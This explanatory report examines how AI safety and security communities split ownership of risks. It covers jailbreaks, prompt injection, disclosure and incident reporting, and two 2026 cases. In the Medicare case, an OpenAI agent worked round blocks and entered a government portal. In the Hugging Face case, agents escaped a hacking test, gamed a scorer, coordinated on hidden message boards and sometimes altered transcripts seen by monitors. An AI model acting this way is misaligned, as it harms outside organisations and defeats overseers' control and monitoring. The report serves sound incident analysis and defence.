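The access dispute also prompted people to ask what the institute should do if it can't count on seeing new models early. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to support Britain's assurance industry, partly through Inspect, its free software for testing models. Several other national institutes already use Inspect, and a common tool would make it cheaper for new testing firms to start. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also suggest research on how to identify AI agents and trace what they have done.

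Ministers would have to widen the institute's present remit to give it the assurance role, which would have been a smaller step in 2023. The founding paper mentions assurance methods for checking compliance with regulation as a possible project, and describes a role for government in making evaluations more standard. Kyle's 2025 letter instead treats assurance as the department's responsibility.

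## Which risks have no clear owner?

People who say that a risk falls between safety and security may be describing any of three situations:

- **Unowned risk:** no community has a method, a standard, a reporting channel and a budget for dealing with it.
- **Disputed risk:** two communities both claim it and treat it by different rules.
- **Failed handover:** one group sees a warning sign that another group would have needed in order to act.

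Each situation needs a different remedy. For an unowned risk, somebody has to start the work, probably with new money. For a disputed risk, the two communities have to agree on who does what, or at least find out that they disagree. A failed handover may need little more than contact details for the right team. Suppose the payment company's security team notices that the agent skipped the manager's approval, finds no intruder and closes the case. The people who train the agent have the skill and the budget to correct it, but nobody has told them about the problem.

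### Jailbreaks

Many people work on jailbreaks, but they disagree about what counts as a failure. Qi and colleagues argued that a security researcher can count a broken guardrail as a failure even if the chatbot then produces a useless bomb recipe. Testing the guardrail is still useful because it may later be used on a chatbot that can produce a working one.

A safety researcher, who usually starts with the harm, may consider the same jailbreak unimportant and instead study a chatbot that gives wrong doses to patients who aren't trying to trick it. The two researchers could agree on all the facts about the jailbreak and still disagree about whether it matters.

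Most companies' security teams don't side with the security researchers. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined how 264 companies that build AI products handle reports of vulnerabilities. Eleven companies' policies mentioned jailbreaks, and only three of those companies accepted reports of them. Google rejected them on the grounds that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all jailbreaks may be impossible. Product security teams generally look for a victim other than the attacker, and a jailbreak often has none. Anthropic, by contrast, expanded its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, to improve its safeguards.

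So someone could publish a conference paper on a jailbreak, and one company could pay them for finding it while another declines. Jailbreaks are a disputed risk, and people in security disagree about them with each other as well as with people in safety.

### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

Suppose an invoice contains a line telling the payment agent to send the money to a different account, and the agent does so. A security engineer would say that an attacker got the system to treat untrusted text as a command. She would check incoming documents for planted instructions and limit what the agent can do, for example by blocking payments to accounts it has never paid before. An alignment researcher might say that the model wrongly treats a stranger's instructions like its operator's. He would train it to tell them apart.

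Lin and colleagues list input checks among the defences against prompt injection, and they also describe an overly trusting model as an alignment problem that attackers can exploit. Both accounts can be true, and a sensible company would check inputs and also make the model less trusting.

It is hard to decide who is responsible when the agent still sends the money, because the alignment researcher could reasonably blame the document checks and the security engineer the training. In *Position*, Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024) cite research showing that people in organisations often assume security is another team's job. They think AI makes this worse because companies haven't settled when the AI team should act and when the security team should.

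Still, someone who finds such a flaw has a good chance of getting a company to look at it. Of the 14 companies in the study by Piao and colleagues that mention prompt injection, 10 accept reports of it. Some accept reports only if the model's output changes a victim's account or data, which would include the misdirected payment but exclude a hidden instruction that makes a chatbot answer in rhyme. A company may act even if its policy doesn't mention AI vulnerabilities, as the coding-agent company Cursor did when it fixed a flaw that let planted instructions run any code the attacker chose.

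Hidden instructions are therefore also a disputed risk, but the dispute is mostly about the diagnosis. This does less damage than the dispute over jailbreaks because everyone agrees that the company has lost money.

### Misuse of a model that works as designed

A man asks a chatbot to write a friendly message from a grandson who has lost his phone, then sends it to 200 pensioners. He hasn't tricked the chatbot, and it has done what he asked. The earlier example of a scam letter showed that the formal definitions Lin and colleagues propose, read strictly, leave such a case outside both safety and security. Lin and colleagues also note that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 counts malicious use as a safety issue.

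In practice, quite a few organisations deal with misuse. Bieringer and colleagues compared nine databases of AI incidents and vulnerabilities and found that six recorded cases of people using AI to attack a system or harm somebody. Some companies keep misuse reports away from their ordinary security teams. The browser maker Brave doesn't count AI misuse as a valid vulnerability, and Google has a separate reward programme for abuse. OpenAI publishes reports on malicious use, and the AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund pays for research on it.

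Evaluators and abuse teams handle misuse by different rules. Before release, an evaluator tests what harm the model could help someone do. After release, an abuse team looks for people who are doing that harm and closes their accounts. Neither can fix the model the way a programmer fixes a bug, because a model that can write a real grandson's message can also write one for a fraudster posing as a grandson. Misuse is therefore a disputed risk that several groups claim. It could also lead to a failed handover if an abuse team sees a new kind of fraud and doesn't tell the evaluators to test for it.

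### Harm with no attacker and no injury

The risks of companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, are harder to assign. One well-known case involves Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. The OECD web post *When it comes to AI incidents*, which gives its authors' own views, lists an allegation that a Character.AI chatbot influenced a teenager toward suicide. The post classifies the case as accidental and unrelated to security. According to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, the company had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users before it announced its bankruptcy in October 2026.

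Any definition of safety counts a death as harm, but it is less clear how to classify harm to a user who suffers no physical injury. The engineering definition that Fearnley and Habli start from covers psychological damage only if it is severe. Safety engineers also took an interest in tiredness and mental overload, but mainly because a tired pilot may react too slowly, not because they wanted to make the pilot happier.

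A widower might talk to a companion chatbot for six hours a day and gradually stop seeing his friends. Nobody has attacked the chatbot, and it works as designed, so a penetration tester would find nothing to report and a functional safety engineer would find no fault that could injure him. He may say that these are the best hours of his day. It isn't even obvious that he has been harmed, which helps explain why there is no agreed test for this kind of harm.

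Piao and colleagues found that discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of the public incidents they linked to companies in their study, but only 5% of companies accepted reports of such problems as vulnerabilities. This gap is weaker evidence of neglect than it looks, because the incidents come from a public database that relies heavily on news reports, and journalists are more likely to hear about an offensive chatbot than a quietly repaired server. A bug bounty is also a poor way to deal with the widower's problem, because it pays for flaws that an engineer can reproduce, and nobody can reproduce six months of his conversations. Piao and colleagues recommend dedicated safety reporting and monitoring of how people use the products, and don't argue that companies should put these harms into their bounty schemes.

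Of the risks discussed here, emotional harm without an attacker comes closest to having no clear owner, though lawmakers have started to fill the gap. California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, operators must also tell the state each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The law creates a reporting channel for the most serious cases but does little for the widower.

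### How somebody reports a software flaw

Bug bounties are part of a wider practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Suppose a researcher finds that she can read other patients' appointments in a hospital's booking software by changing a number in the web address.

1. She tells the software company privately and doesn't publish the flaw.
2. The company confirms the flaw and reserves a number for it in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list that dates from 1999.
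3. The company writes a repair while the researcher keeps quiet for an agreed period.
4. The company releases the repair, and the flaw becomes public under its CVE number. Hospitals can then check whether they use the affected version and update it.

The US National Vulnerability Database adds a severity score. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) measures the days between the reservation of a CVE number and its publication, when the company knows about the flaw but the public doesn't. Secrecy is acceptable during this period because a fix is on its way, but there is less reason for it if criminals already know about the flaw.

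### Why many AI flaws don't fit

Bieringer and colleagues argue that this process is "doomed to fail" if people apply it unchanged to attacks on AI. The most serious problem is that the flaw may have no fix. If the booking software were a chatbot that sometimes revealed appointments when a user phrased a question oddly, the company might retrain it and block that question but still be unable to stop other phrasings from working, so the quiet period would have no natural end.

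A CVE number also identifies a particular flaw in a particular product, whereas many weaknesses of AI models are general. Researchers already know that an attacker can fool almost any image classifier, so another report of this adds little. It would be more useful to know which weaknesses attackers exploit in practice, and how, so Bieringer and colleagues want reports to concentrate on those. They also expect far more incidents than in ordinary software, because an attacker may find hundreds of inputs that work. A process that involves engineers, lawyers and press officers can't run hundreds of times.

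It can be hard to know whom to tell about the chatbot's fault, which might come from the booking company's instructions, from a general-purpose model the company rents, or from bad data that somebody else collected years ago. The booking company can't retrain a rented model, and the model's developer may never have heard of the hospital. The developer may also refuse to let outsiders inspect the model because it is valuable property, and then nobody else can confirm the cause.

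The seriousness of an AI flaw depends on what people use the model for. Bieringer and colleagues give the example of an attacker who makes a vision system confuse red and green. This might lead to the wrong price for apples at a supermarket checkout, but it could kill somebody at a traffic light if the system is in a self-driving car. A single severity score for the model would be wrong for at least one of these uses.

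They propose that companies collect harmful inputs and share them in batches, so that everyone can prepare defences together. They also propose that an independent body oversee the reporting. Sharing in batches would save work, but an attack might spread for months while a company waited to fill a batch.

Piao and colleagues' findings suggest that "doomed to fail" is too strong. Companies that described AI vulnerabilities by their consequences, such as one customer reading another's data, accepted 91% of the kinds they mentioned. Nine out of 10 accepted reports of model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by questioning it repeatedly. Existing schemes seem to cope well when an AI flaw leads to a familiar kind of damage. They are much less suited to hallucination, in which a model states something false as fact. Of the seven companies that mentioned it, one accepted reports of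 it.

The study also found that 96 of the 264 companies had no public way to report a vulnerability of any kind, so even a researcher who had found a conventional flaw would have had nowhere to send it. For these companies, publishing an email address would help more than a better definition.

### Should every incident go on the same form?

People can use incident reports to record harm from AI, whether or not an attacker was involved. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has a common reporting framework with 29 fields, including who was harmed and how. According to Bieringer and colleagues, none of the fields focuses on an attacker or what an attacker can do.

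The OECD post, whose writers worked with Bieringer and colleagues on *Position*, explains why this matters with two failures of facial recognition. In the first, a camera system fails to recognise people with certain facial features as human. In the second, people alter their faces so that a home security camera won't notice them. A form that records only the harm would be adequate for the first case. For the second, a security team also needs to know how easily somebody can copy the disguise, how many people know about it and which other cameras use the same components. Without this information, the team can't decide whether publishing the report would help householders more than burglars.

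The post also argues against the opposite mistake of making everybody fill in a security form. A person harmed by a biased system can't describe the attack, because there wasn't one. The post gives the example of a leaf of lettuce, which can kill without anyone attacking the food supply.

The post suggests either adding security fields that people complete only when an attacker may be involved, or creating a parallel process for security incidents. The first seems better, because people often can't tell at the start which kind of incident they have. A hospital that finds a wrong dose in its records may need weeks to discover whether a nurse mistyped it or an intruder changed it. A single form would let the hospital add the security details later, while separate processes would force it to guess, and a wrong guess would send the warning to people who can't use it. The post acknowledges this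 problem and asks for a clear way to reclassify a safety incident as a security incident.

### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia needed a route in the other direction. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI model researching public spending on medicine was repeatedly blocked and looked for ways round the blocks, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in *Press conference* (2026). It got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and read public and non-public files. Investigators did not believe it had reached any personal information.

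Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents released to parliament. In Australian time:

- **19 June:** the agent fails to get non-public data from another health agency, then breaks into the Medicare portal.
- **12 August:** by this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach after reviewing billions of past runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, about a "security vulnerability". The message goes to an inbox for tips from the public.
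- **11 September:** the agency's cybersecurity staff see the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily check.
- **15 September:** they confirm the vulnerability.
- **19 September:** nine days after the email, the news reaches the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

OpenAI took 83 days to tell Services Australia about the breach, and had documented it at least 29 days before doing so. This was a failed handover, because OpenAI had information the agency needed to repair its server and look for other damage.

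Vulnerability disclosure worked well for half of this event. The portal had a conventional flaw that let anyone make the server carry out instructions through its public interface. OpenAI reported the flaw by email, and the agency's specialists confirmed it and worked on the repair. But OpenAI also reported in the email that an AI model had found and used the flaw while trying to finish a research task. The staff who check a vulnerability inbox look for flaws in their own servers and can't do much about an American company's model. The people at the AI Safety Institute, who might have wanted to ask what else the model had done, heard about it later.

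Slow internal review and an email to the wrong inbox explain more of the delay than the separation of safety and security does. Most of the delay came before anyone in Australia knew, and nothing in the documents suggests that OpenAI spent those weeks arguing about whether the breach was a safety matter. The National Cyber Security Coordinator waited as long as the AI Safety Institute to hear about the breach, although Albanese said that the agency had told another security body, the national Cyber Security Centre, a few days earlier, on 15 September.

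### What reporting laws would have required

California and New York have passed laws that require AI developers to report "critical safety incidents". California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, as The Paypers (2026) reports in *New York RAISE Act*. Data-breach laws, by contrast, concern personal information.

| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Would it have covered the Medicare breach? |
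|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Probably not, because the harm was too small |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | No, because it was not yet in force |
| Australia's data-breach scheme | The organisation that holds the data | Breaches of personal information that are likely to cause serious harm | As soon as practicable, after up to 30 days to assess a suspected breach | Probably not, because the agent apparently saw no personal information |

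If the American deadlines had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August under New York's rule and by 27 August under California's. It wrote to Services Australia on 10 September. But California's definition of a reportable incident is narrow. It covers deaths or injuries after somebody steals a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that breaks into a foreign statistics portal and reads some files probably meets none of these conditions. Even if it met one, the report would go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which has no particular reason to know which Australian agency to contact.

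Data-breach laws fail for a different reason, which is that they put the duty to report on the organisation that loses the data, because intruders don't usually report themselves. In this case the agent's developer was willing to report, and Services Australia didn't know that anything had happened, so giving it a duty to report could not have made the reporting period begin any sooner. A law for this kind of incident would have to make the developer tell the owner of the system the agent entered.

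Australia may make AI incident reporting compulsory. Its government called the Medicare breach an "AI-driven cyber incident" in PM&C's *Terms of Reference* for a review, and in November it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One of them, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to consider compulsory "AI safety reporting" with time limits, including for "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". This wording would cover the Medicare agent whether officials considered it a safety problem or a security problem.

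However, the Australian government has only agreed to consider the recommendation. The headline of The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) makes the plan sound more definite than the recommendation does. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no new duty and set no starting date. Until such a duty exists, Australia depends on companies to report breaches voluntarily. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI has apologised to members of parliament and described new internal measures for dealing with rogue agents.

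### Which risks are covered?

The table compares these cases with two risks engineers have dealt with for decades. It includes funders whose programmes have covered the risk, even if those programmes have closed. An entry means only that something exists, and it may not work well.

Every row of the table has at least one entry, which counts against the claim that whole classes of AI risk have escaped attention. Only the last row meets the strict definition of an unowned risk, because no community has all four of a method, a standard, a reporting channel and a budget for it. Ordinary mistakes are the next closest to being unowned. Safety engineers have methods for them, but the most suitable research programme has closed. For most of the other AI risks, the reporting channel is the weakest entry.

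| Risk | Threat model | Method | Standard | Reporting channel | Funder | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car's electronics fail | A fault | Hazard analysis | ISO 26262 | Vehicle recall systems | Car makers | Well covered |
| An intruder steals records or a model | An outsider or a dishonest employee | Penetration tests | ISO/IEC 27000 family | Vulnerability disclosure and data-breach notices | Companies' security budgets | Well covered |
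| An agent obeys hidden instructions | An outsider who plants text | Attack tests, input checks and training | ISO/IEC 27090 | Most disclosure policies that mention it | AI Security Institute | Disputed, but fairly well covered |
| A user jailbreaks a chatbot | The user | Red teaming | EU Code of Practice, for the most capable models | A few bug bounties and some separate forms | AI Security Institute | Disputed |
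| Somebody misuses a model that works as designed | The user | Tests of dangerous abilities and monitoring of accounts | EU Code of Practice, for the gravest uses | Companies' abuse teams and incident databases | AI Security Institute | Disputed |
| An agent breaks into another organisation's system | The agent | Control evaluations | EU Code of Practice, in part | Vulnerability disclosure for the system, but little for the agent's behaviour | AI Security Institute and Coefficient Giving | Failed handover in the Medicare case |
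| A model makes an ordinary mistake | Nobody | Failure rates and risk assessment for each use | Article 15 of the EU AI Act, for high-risk uses | Incident databases and very few bug bounties | NSF, in a call that has closed | Partly covered |
| A companion chatbot leaves a user isolated | Nobody | No agreed test | No settled standard | Courts and incident databases | No major AI safety call | Closest to unowned |

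## How did the 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident cross the categories?

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The break-in was a security incident for Hugging Face and a safety failure for OpenAI. OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never planned to release. Agents running on these models left the test environment and obtained credentials, private code and some internal data from Hugging Face's systems.

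By the direction test, the incident was a safety problem for OpenAI, whose system caused the harm, and a security problem for Hugging Face, whose system was harmed. By the intent test, it was an accident if only people's intentions count. Hugging Face's chief executive said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes the reasoning of an agent that recognised it was attacking an outside company, probably without permission, and carried on. The agents were therefore an example of the misaligned model that fits neither tradition.

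### Three warnings before the intrusion

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but people at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble since May. The table relies mainly on the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Who knew | What they called it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team at OpenAI | Unknown | Nothing that stopped later tests |
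| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call responders | Activity from a hacking test | Let the test run |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI's security responders and their leaders | A security incident | Repaired a shared service, after which tests resumed |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face's security team | An intrusion by an unknown attacker's AI agents | Stopped it, told law enforcement and published a warning |
| 17 July | OpenAI | Another company's security incident | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
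| 19–20 July | OpenAI's responders | Unexpected model behaviour | Stopped the tests, found the connection and told Hugging Face |

In May, agents in training runs started posting messages to one another on an improvised board and reaching the internet. OpenAI had meant to prevent both. An internal team noticed an agent doing this, but OpenAI doesn't name the team or say what it called the behaviour.

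On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to hack software, and found that the agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test. OpenAI doesn't explain this advice, but the staff could have seen the activity as a normal part of the test. A program that probes its surroundings may well be an intruder on an ordinary company network, but during a hacking test the same behavior may only mean that the test is working.

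On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had disabled a shared service, responders opened a security incident. They found that agents had taken control of the service, so they took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, fixed the known weakness and told the software's maker. These were sensible steps for a security incident, but they didn't change the agents' tendency to look for ways out. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents had internet access again and a new message board.

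According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in a blog post published the same day that they "should have".

A security team needed to know about the message board because an engineer who assumed that the agents couldn't communicate would have badly overestimated her defences. Suppose that 1,200 agents each have a 0.1% chance of getting past a barrier, and that a second barrier behind it is equally strong. If the agents work alone, each has a one in a million chance of passing both, and the chance that any of them succeeds is about 0.12%. If they share what they learn, one agent's success at the first barrier lets all 1,200 try the second. The chance that at least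 one agent gets past a given barrier is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%, so the chance that the group passes both is about 49%.

The label also misled OpenAI after the intrusion. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it asked as a customer what an attacker might have done to its data. OpenAI had not yet considered that the attacker might be its own agents. Two days later, an alert about OpenAI's systems led to an investigation, and on 20 July the two companies compared evidence and found that it matched.

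OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July in an announcement filed under "Security", which called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident". Three days later, Fortune (2026) quoted a spokesperson calling it "an important moment for AI safety". In September, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which OpenAI filed under research and safety, set out how the company would track and disclose such behaviour. OpenAI published six further cases at the same time. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported them under the headline *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, but the article's page title calls them "misalignment incidents". The labels could have changed without bad faith, because other companies first needed to know how to defend themselves, and OpenAI took weeks to work out why the agents had behaved as they did.

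### Two inquiries and what neither examined

CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, helped OpenAI validate its account of what the agents had done on OpenAI's and Hugging Face's networks. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated why the agents did it. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is based on six days at OpenAI, about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board.

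Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers by cheating, but they believed the automated scorer would also check their methods. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. The scorer did not check methods, so the attack did not improve their scores.

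OpenAI's figures support the idea that impossible tasks were an important cause. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A penetration tester who examined only the test environment could have found the way out without learning why so many agents would try to use it.

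OpenAI similarly divided its conclusions into one chapter of lessons for security and another for alignment. The security chapter recommends several independent controls, because agents may get past any one of them. The alignment chapter covers agents that cheat, rarely give up and communicate through unapproved channels. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considered the breach as much a failure of alignment as of security.

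The division is useful because someone who writes firewall rules and someone who designs training tasks need different advice. But according to OpenAI and the investigators, neither outside inquiry examined the decisions to keep testing on 27 June and to resume on 7 July. CrowdStrike examined what the agents had done. Wijk and colleagues mostly studied 7 to 13 July and did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned repairs. The public therefore depends on OpenAI for information about this failed handover, and OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it detected and responded to the warnings.

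### One plan for safety, security and alignment

OpenAI concluded that agents can behave in ways that "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". It is therefore adding rules for misalignment to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The rules will define which behaviours staff must escalate, how reports reach the right people and which teams must respond. They will also specify who can pause a test, notify other companies or approve a restart.

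Alerts will go to researchers as well as security engineers. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On-call staff would therefore need a reason to let a test continue, rather than a reason to stop it, as was apparently the case in June.

Whether the rule would have stopped the June test depends on what counts as a false alarm. The responders knew that the activity came from a hacking test, and a tired engineer might have treated that as enough reason to call the alert a false alarm. OpenAI plans to make unauthorised coordination between agents a reason to escalate in itself, which should prevent this. But if most alerts are harmless, staff may learn to dismiss them quickly, and a 30-minute deadline could encourage that.

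The plan also doesn't guarantee that a warning will reach people outside the company. OpenAI already knew about the Medicare breach when it published the plan on 26 August, but it took another 15 days to tell the Australian agency. The new rules were still in development, so the delay is only weak evidence about how well they will work.

### When safety filters stopped the defenders

Hugging Face wanted AI to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the logs because they contained real attack commands. The filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", Hugging Face wrote. By contrast, OpenAI had turned off its own filters against hacking for the agents that carried out the attack, to measure the most they could do.

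The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on their own computers, which kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. They finished the analysis in hours, though it would usually have taken days.

Developers could easily miss this problem in their tests. A filter can have a very low overall rate of wrongful refusals and still refuse nearly every incident responder, because ordinary users hardly ever submit an attacker's commands. Better analysis of the text may not help much, because a responder and an attacker can submit the same text, and the filter would need information about the user to tell them apart.

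OpenAI has a programme that gives approved defenders fuller access to its models, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to it after the attack. This is a reasonable solution for companies that apply in time, but a small company may not think to apply until it has an intruder. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an incident. It also says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

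### A database entry and a lawsuit

The OECD's incident monitor can give an event two labels, and its entry *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* appears under both "Robustness & digital security" and "Safety". The entry's explanation, written by an AI and not an official OECD view, calls the event a malfunction that disrupted critical infrastructure. "Critical infrastructure" seems too strong a term for a website where people share models, and the entry lists the harms as economic or property damage and damage to reputation.

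California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He claims that OpenAI's practices endanger the public, which would make them a "public nuisance" under state law, and that the company made deceptive promises about safety and security (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Neither claim depends on whether the event was a safety incident or a security incident. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them.

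The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the event as "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and calls it "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was working to address "misaligned model activity" and said every major AI lab had identified this challenge.

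The two sides' words imply different kinds of blame. Calling the event OpenAI's attack implies that OpenAI did something to another company, while calling it misalignment implies that OpenAI had a research problem its competitors share. A developer may find "attack" more convenient after a jailbreak, but here OpenAI's own agents did the attacking, so "misalignment" suits the company better. That term is also accurate, and it doesn't settle whether OpenAI took reasonable care.

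### Was the vocabulary to blame?

California's complaint suggests that OpenAI ran dangerous models behind barriers that were too weak and didn't monitor the models closely enough. This is a simpler explanation than a confusion of categories. Better barriers and monitoring could have prevented the attack, whatever people had called the earlier warnings.

There is good evidence for this explanation. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors with the incident in mind. The monitors may also be less dependable if agents alter the records they leave. Wijk and colleagues found small alterations in about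 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, although OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its monitors read.

Weak barriers explain how the agents got out. A lack of monitoring only partly explains the incident, because a monitor raised an alert on 27 June. The people who investigated it found the message board and let the test continue. On 5 July, other responders found that agents had taken over a service, and the tests were running again two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having both "missed and failed to act on" such signs. More monitoring would have helped with the signs it missed, but not necessarily with the ones it failed to act on.

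The categories could have contributed to those decisions. Responders looking for an intruder would have been relieved to find a test, and the people who opened a security incident considered it over once they had closed the hole. An alignment researcher seeing the same evidence might have asked why agents that were supposed to work separately had organised themselves.

There are also more ordinary explanations. The July response began on the Sunday of a holiday weekend, and OpenAI may have been rushing to finish its tests. More importantly, the responders in June had already connected the activity to a message board, but the leaders of the July response didn't know the board existed. That information seems to have been lost between two groups of incident responders, so a boundary between safety and security can't be the whole reason.

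OpenAI's remark about incident categories is the most direct evidence that vocabulary played a part. However, OpenAI is facing a lawsuit and would probably rather have met a new kind of problem than have mishandled an old one. The messages staff exchanged on 27 June and 5 July would be better evidence. California has subpoenaed OpenAI but complains that it has received little beyond public information and redacted descriptions of some incidents.

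### Can stronger barriers solve the problem?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, gave her personal view on her blog Planned Obsolescence, calling the attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". If she is right, companies can't count on escapes that do limited harm to reveal each weakness. In early July, OpenAI closed the route it knew about, and the agents found another within days. That is discouraging, but it is an argument against fixing one weakness at a time, and OpenAI now plans several independent layers of defence.

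A security engineer could argue that a company should concentrate on the boundary because it is the only part it can really control. She can test whether a barrier holds, but she can't inspect a model's aims in the same way. Good behaviour by most agents isn't enough. OpenAI quotes agents that called the hacking unethical and refused to take part, but their refusal did not prevent the attack.

Still, a barrier works much better when fewer agents try to get past it. After the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT could make its models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. If only 12 of the 1,200 agents in the two-barrier example tried to get out, their chance of passing both barriers would be about 0.014% instead of 49%, even if they shared everything they learned. To get the same result with barriers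 alone, the engineer would have to make each one about 100 times harder to pass, but in July the agents got through using weaknesses that nobody at OpenAI knew about.

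## Do the words cause the gaps, and would clearer words close them?

If the words cause the gaps, better words would be a quick fix, since a company can rewrite an incident form in an afternoon but needs years to train an engineer. The argument is that labels affect what people record, fund and notice. Responders who open a "security incident" look for a vulnerability, fix it and close the case, as OpenAI's staff seem to have done in July 2026. That process doesn't require anyone to ask why the agents were looking for vulnerabilities.

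Other causes could leave the same gaps, but they lead to different predictions about what would happen if people changed only the words.

| Explanation | How it would produce a gap | What a change of words alone would do |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | A form or a funding call has a place for one kind of problem and none for another | People start to record and fund what they used to miss |
| Training | Security engineers learn to look for intruders, and safety engineers learn to look for faults | Very little, until people learn each other's methods |
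| Incentives | Researchers win grants and promotion for work inside one field | Researchers describe the same work differently |
| Liability | A company may pay less if a failure counts as somebody else's attack | Companies pick whichever new word costs them least |
| Politics | Ministers favour some risks and drop others | The agenda follows the government, whatever the name |

The cases described so far don't all support the same explanation. Britain's institute went on studying loss of control under its new name, which counts against the labels explanation, and it stopped working on bias because a minister said so. In the Hugging Face lawsuit, each side uses the word that suits its case. The labels explanation better fits the OECD's incident form, which has no obvious place for information about an attacker. The causes can also reinforce one another. Separate words may have helped to create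 separate departments, which could now survive a change of vocabulary.

To isolate the effect of the label, researchers could show 200 on-call engineers the same report of agents using an improvised message board. They would call it a security alert for a randomly chosen half and a safety alert for the rest, then count how many in each half told the people who train the model. The engineers' training and incentives would be about the same in both halves, so a large difference would be due to the label. Some languages have only one word for both safety and security, which already allows a weaker comparison.

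### A language with one word

The Center for AI Policy describes English as one of the few languages that distinguish safety from security. German has *Sicherheit* for both, and German engineers add a qualifier when they need one, as in *funktionale Sicherheit* for functional safety. Chinese has *anquan* for both, and Chinese engineers add qualifiers to it to form their settled terms for functional safety, information security and cybersecurity.

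Zhao, who works at Wuhan University, argues that this isn't enough because Chinese lacks a general word for security. The existing compounds don't clearly cover guards at a building, a compromised supplier or the theft of a model. Chinese researchers know that safety and security differ, Zhao writes, but they have to explain the difference each time, and it doesn't become a regular part of titles, course modules or review checklists.

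Zhao proposes using *anbao* for security and keeping *anquan* for safety. Chinese diplomats already use *anbao* for guarding people and institutions, for example in an arrangement between China's embassy in Peru and the Peruvian police. Zhao rejects another candidate, *anfang*, because it suggests burglar alarms and surveillance cameras.

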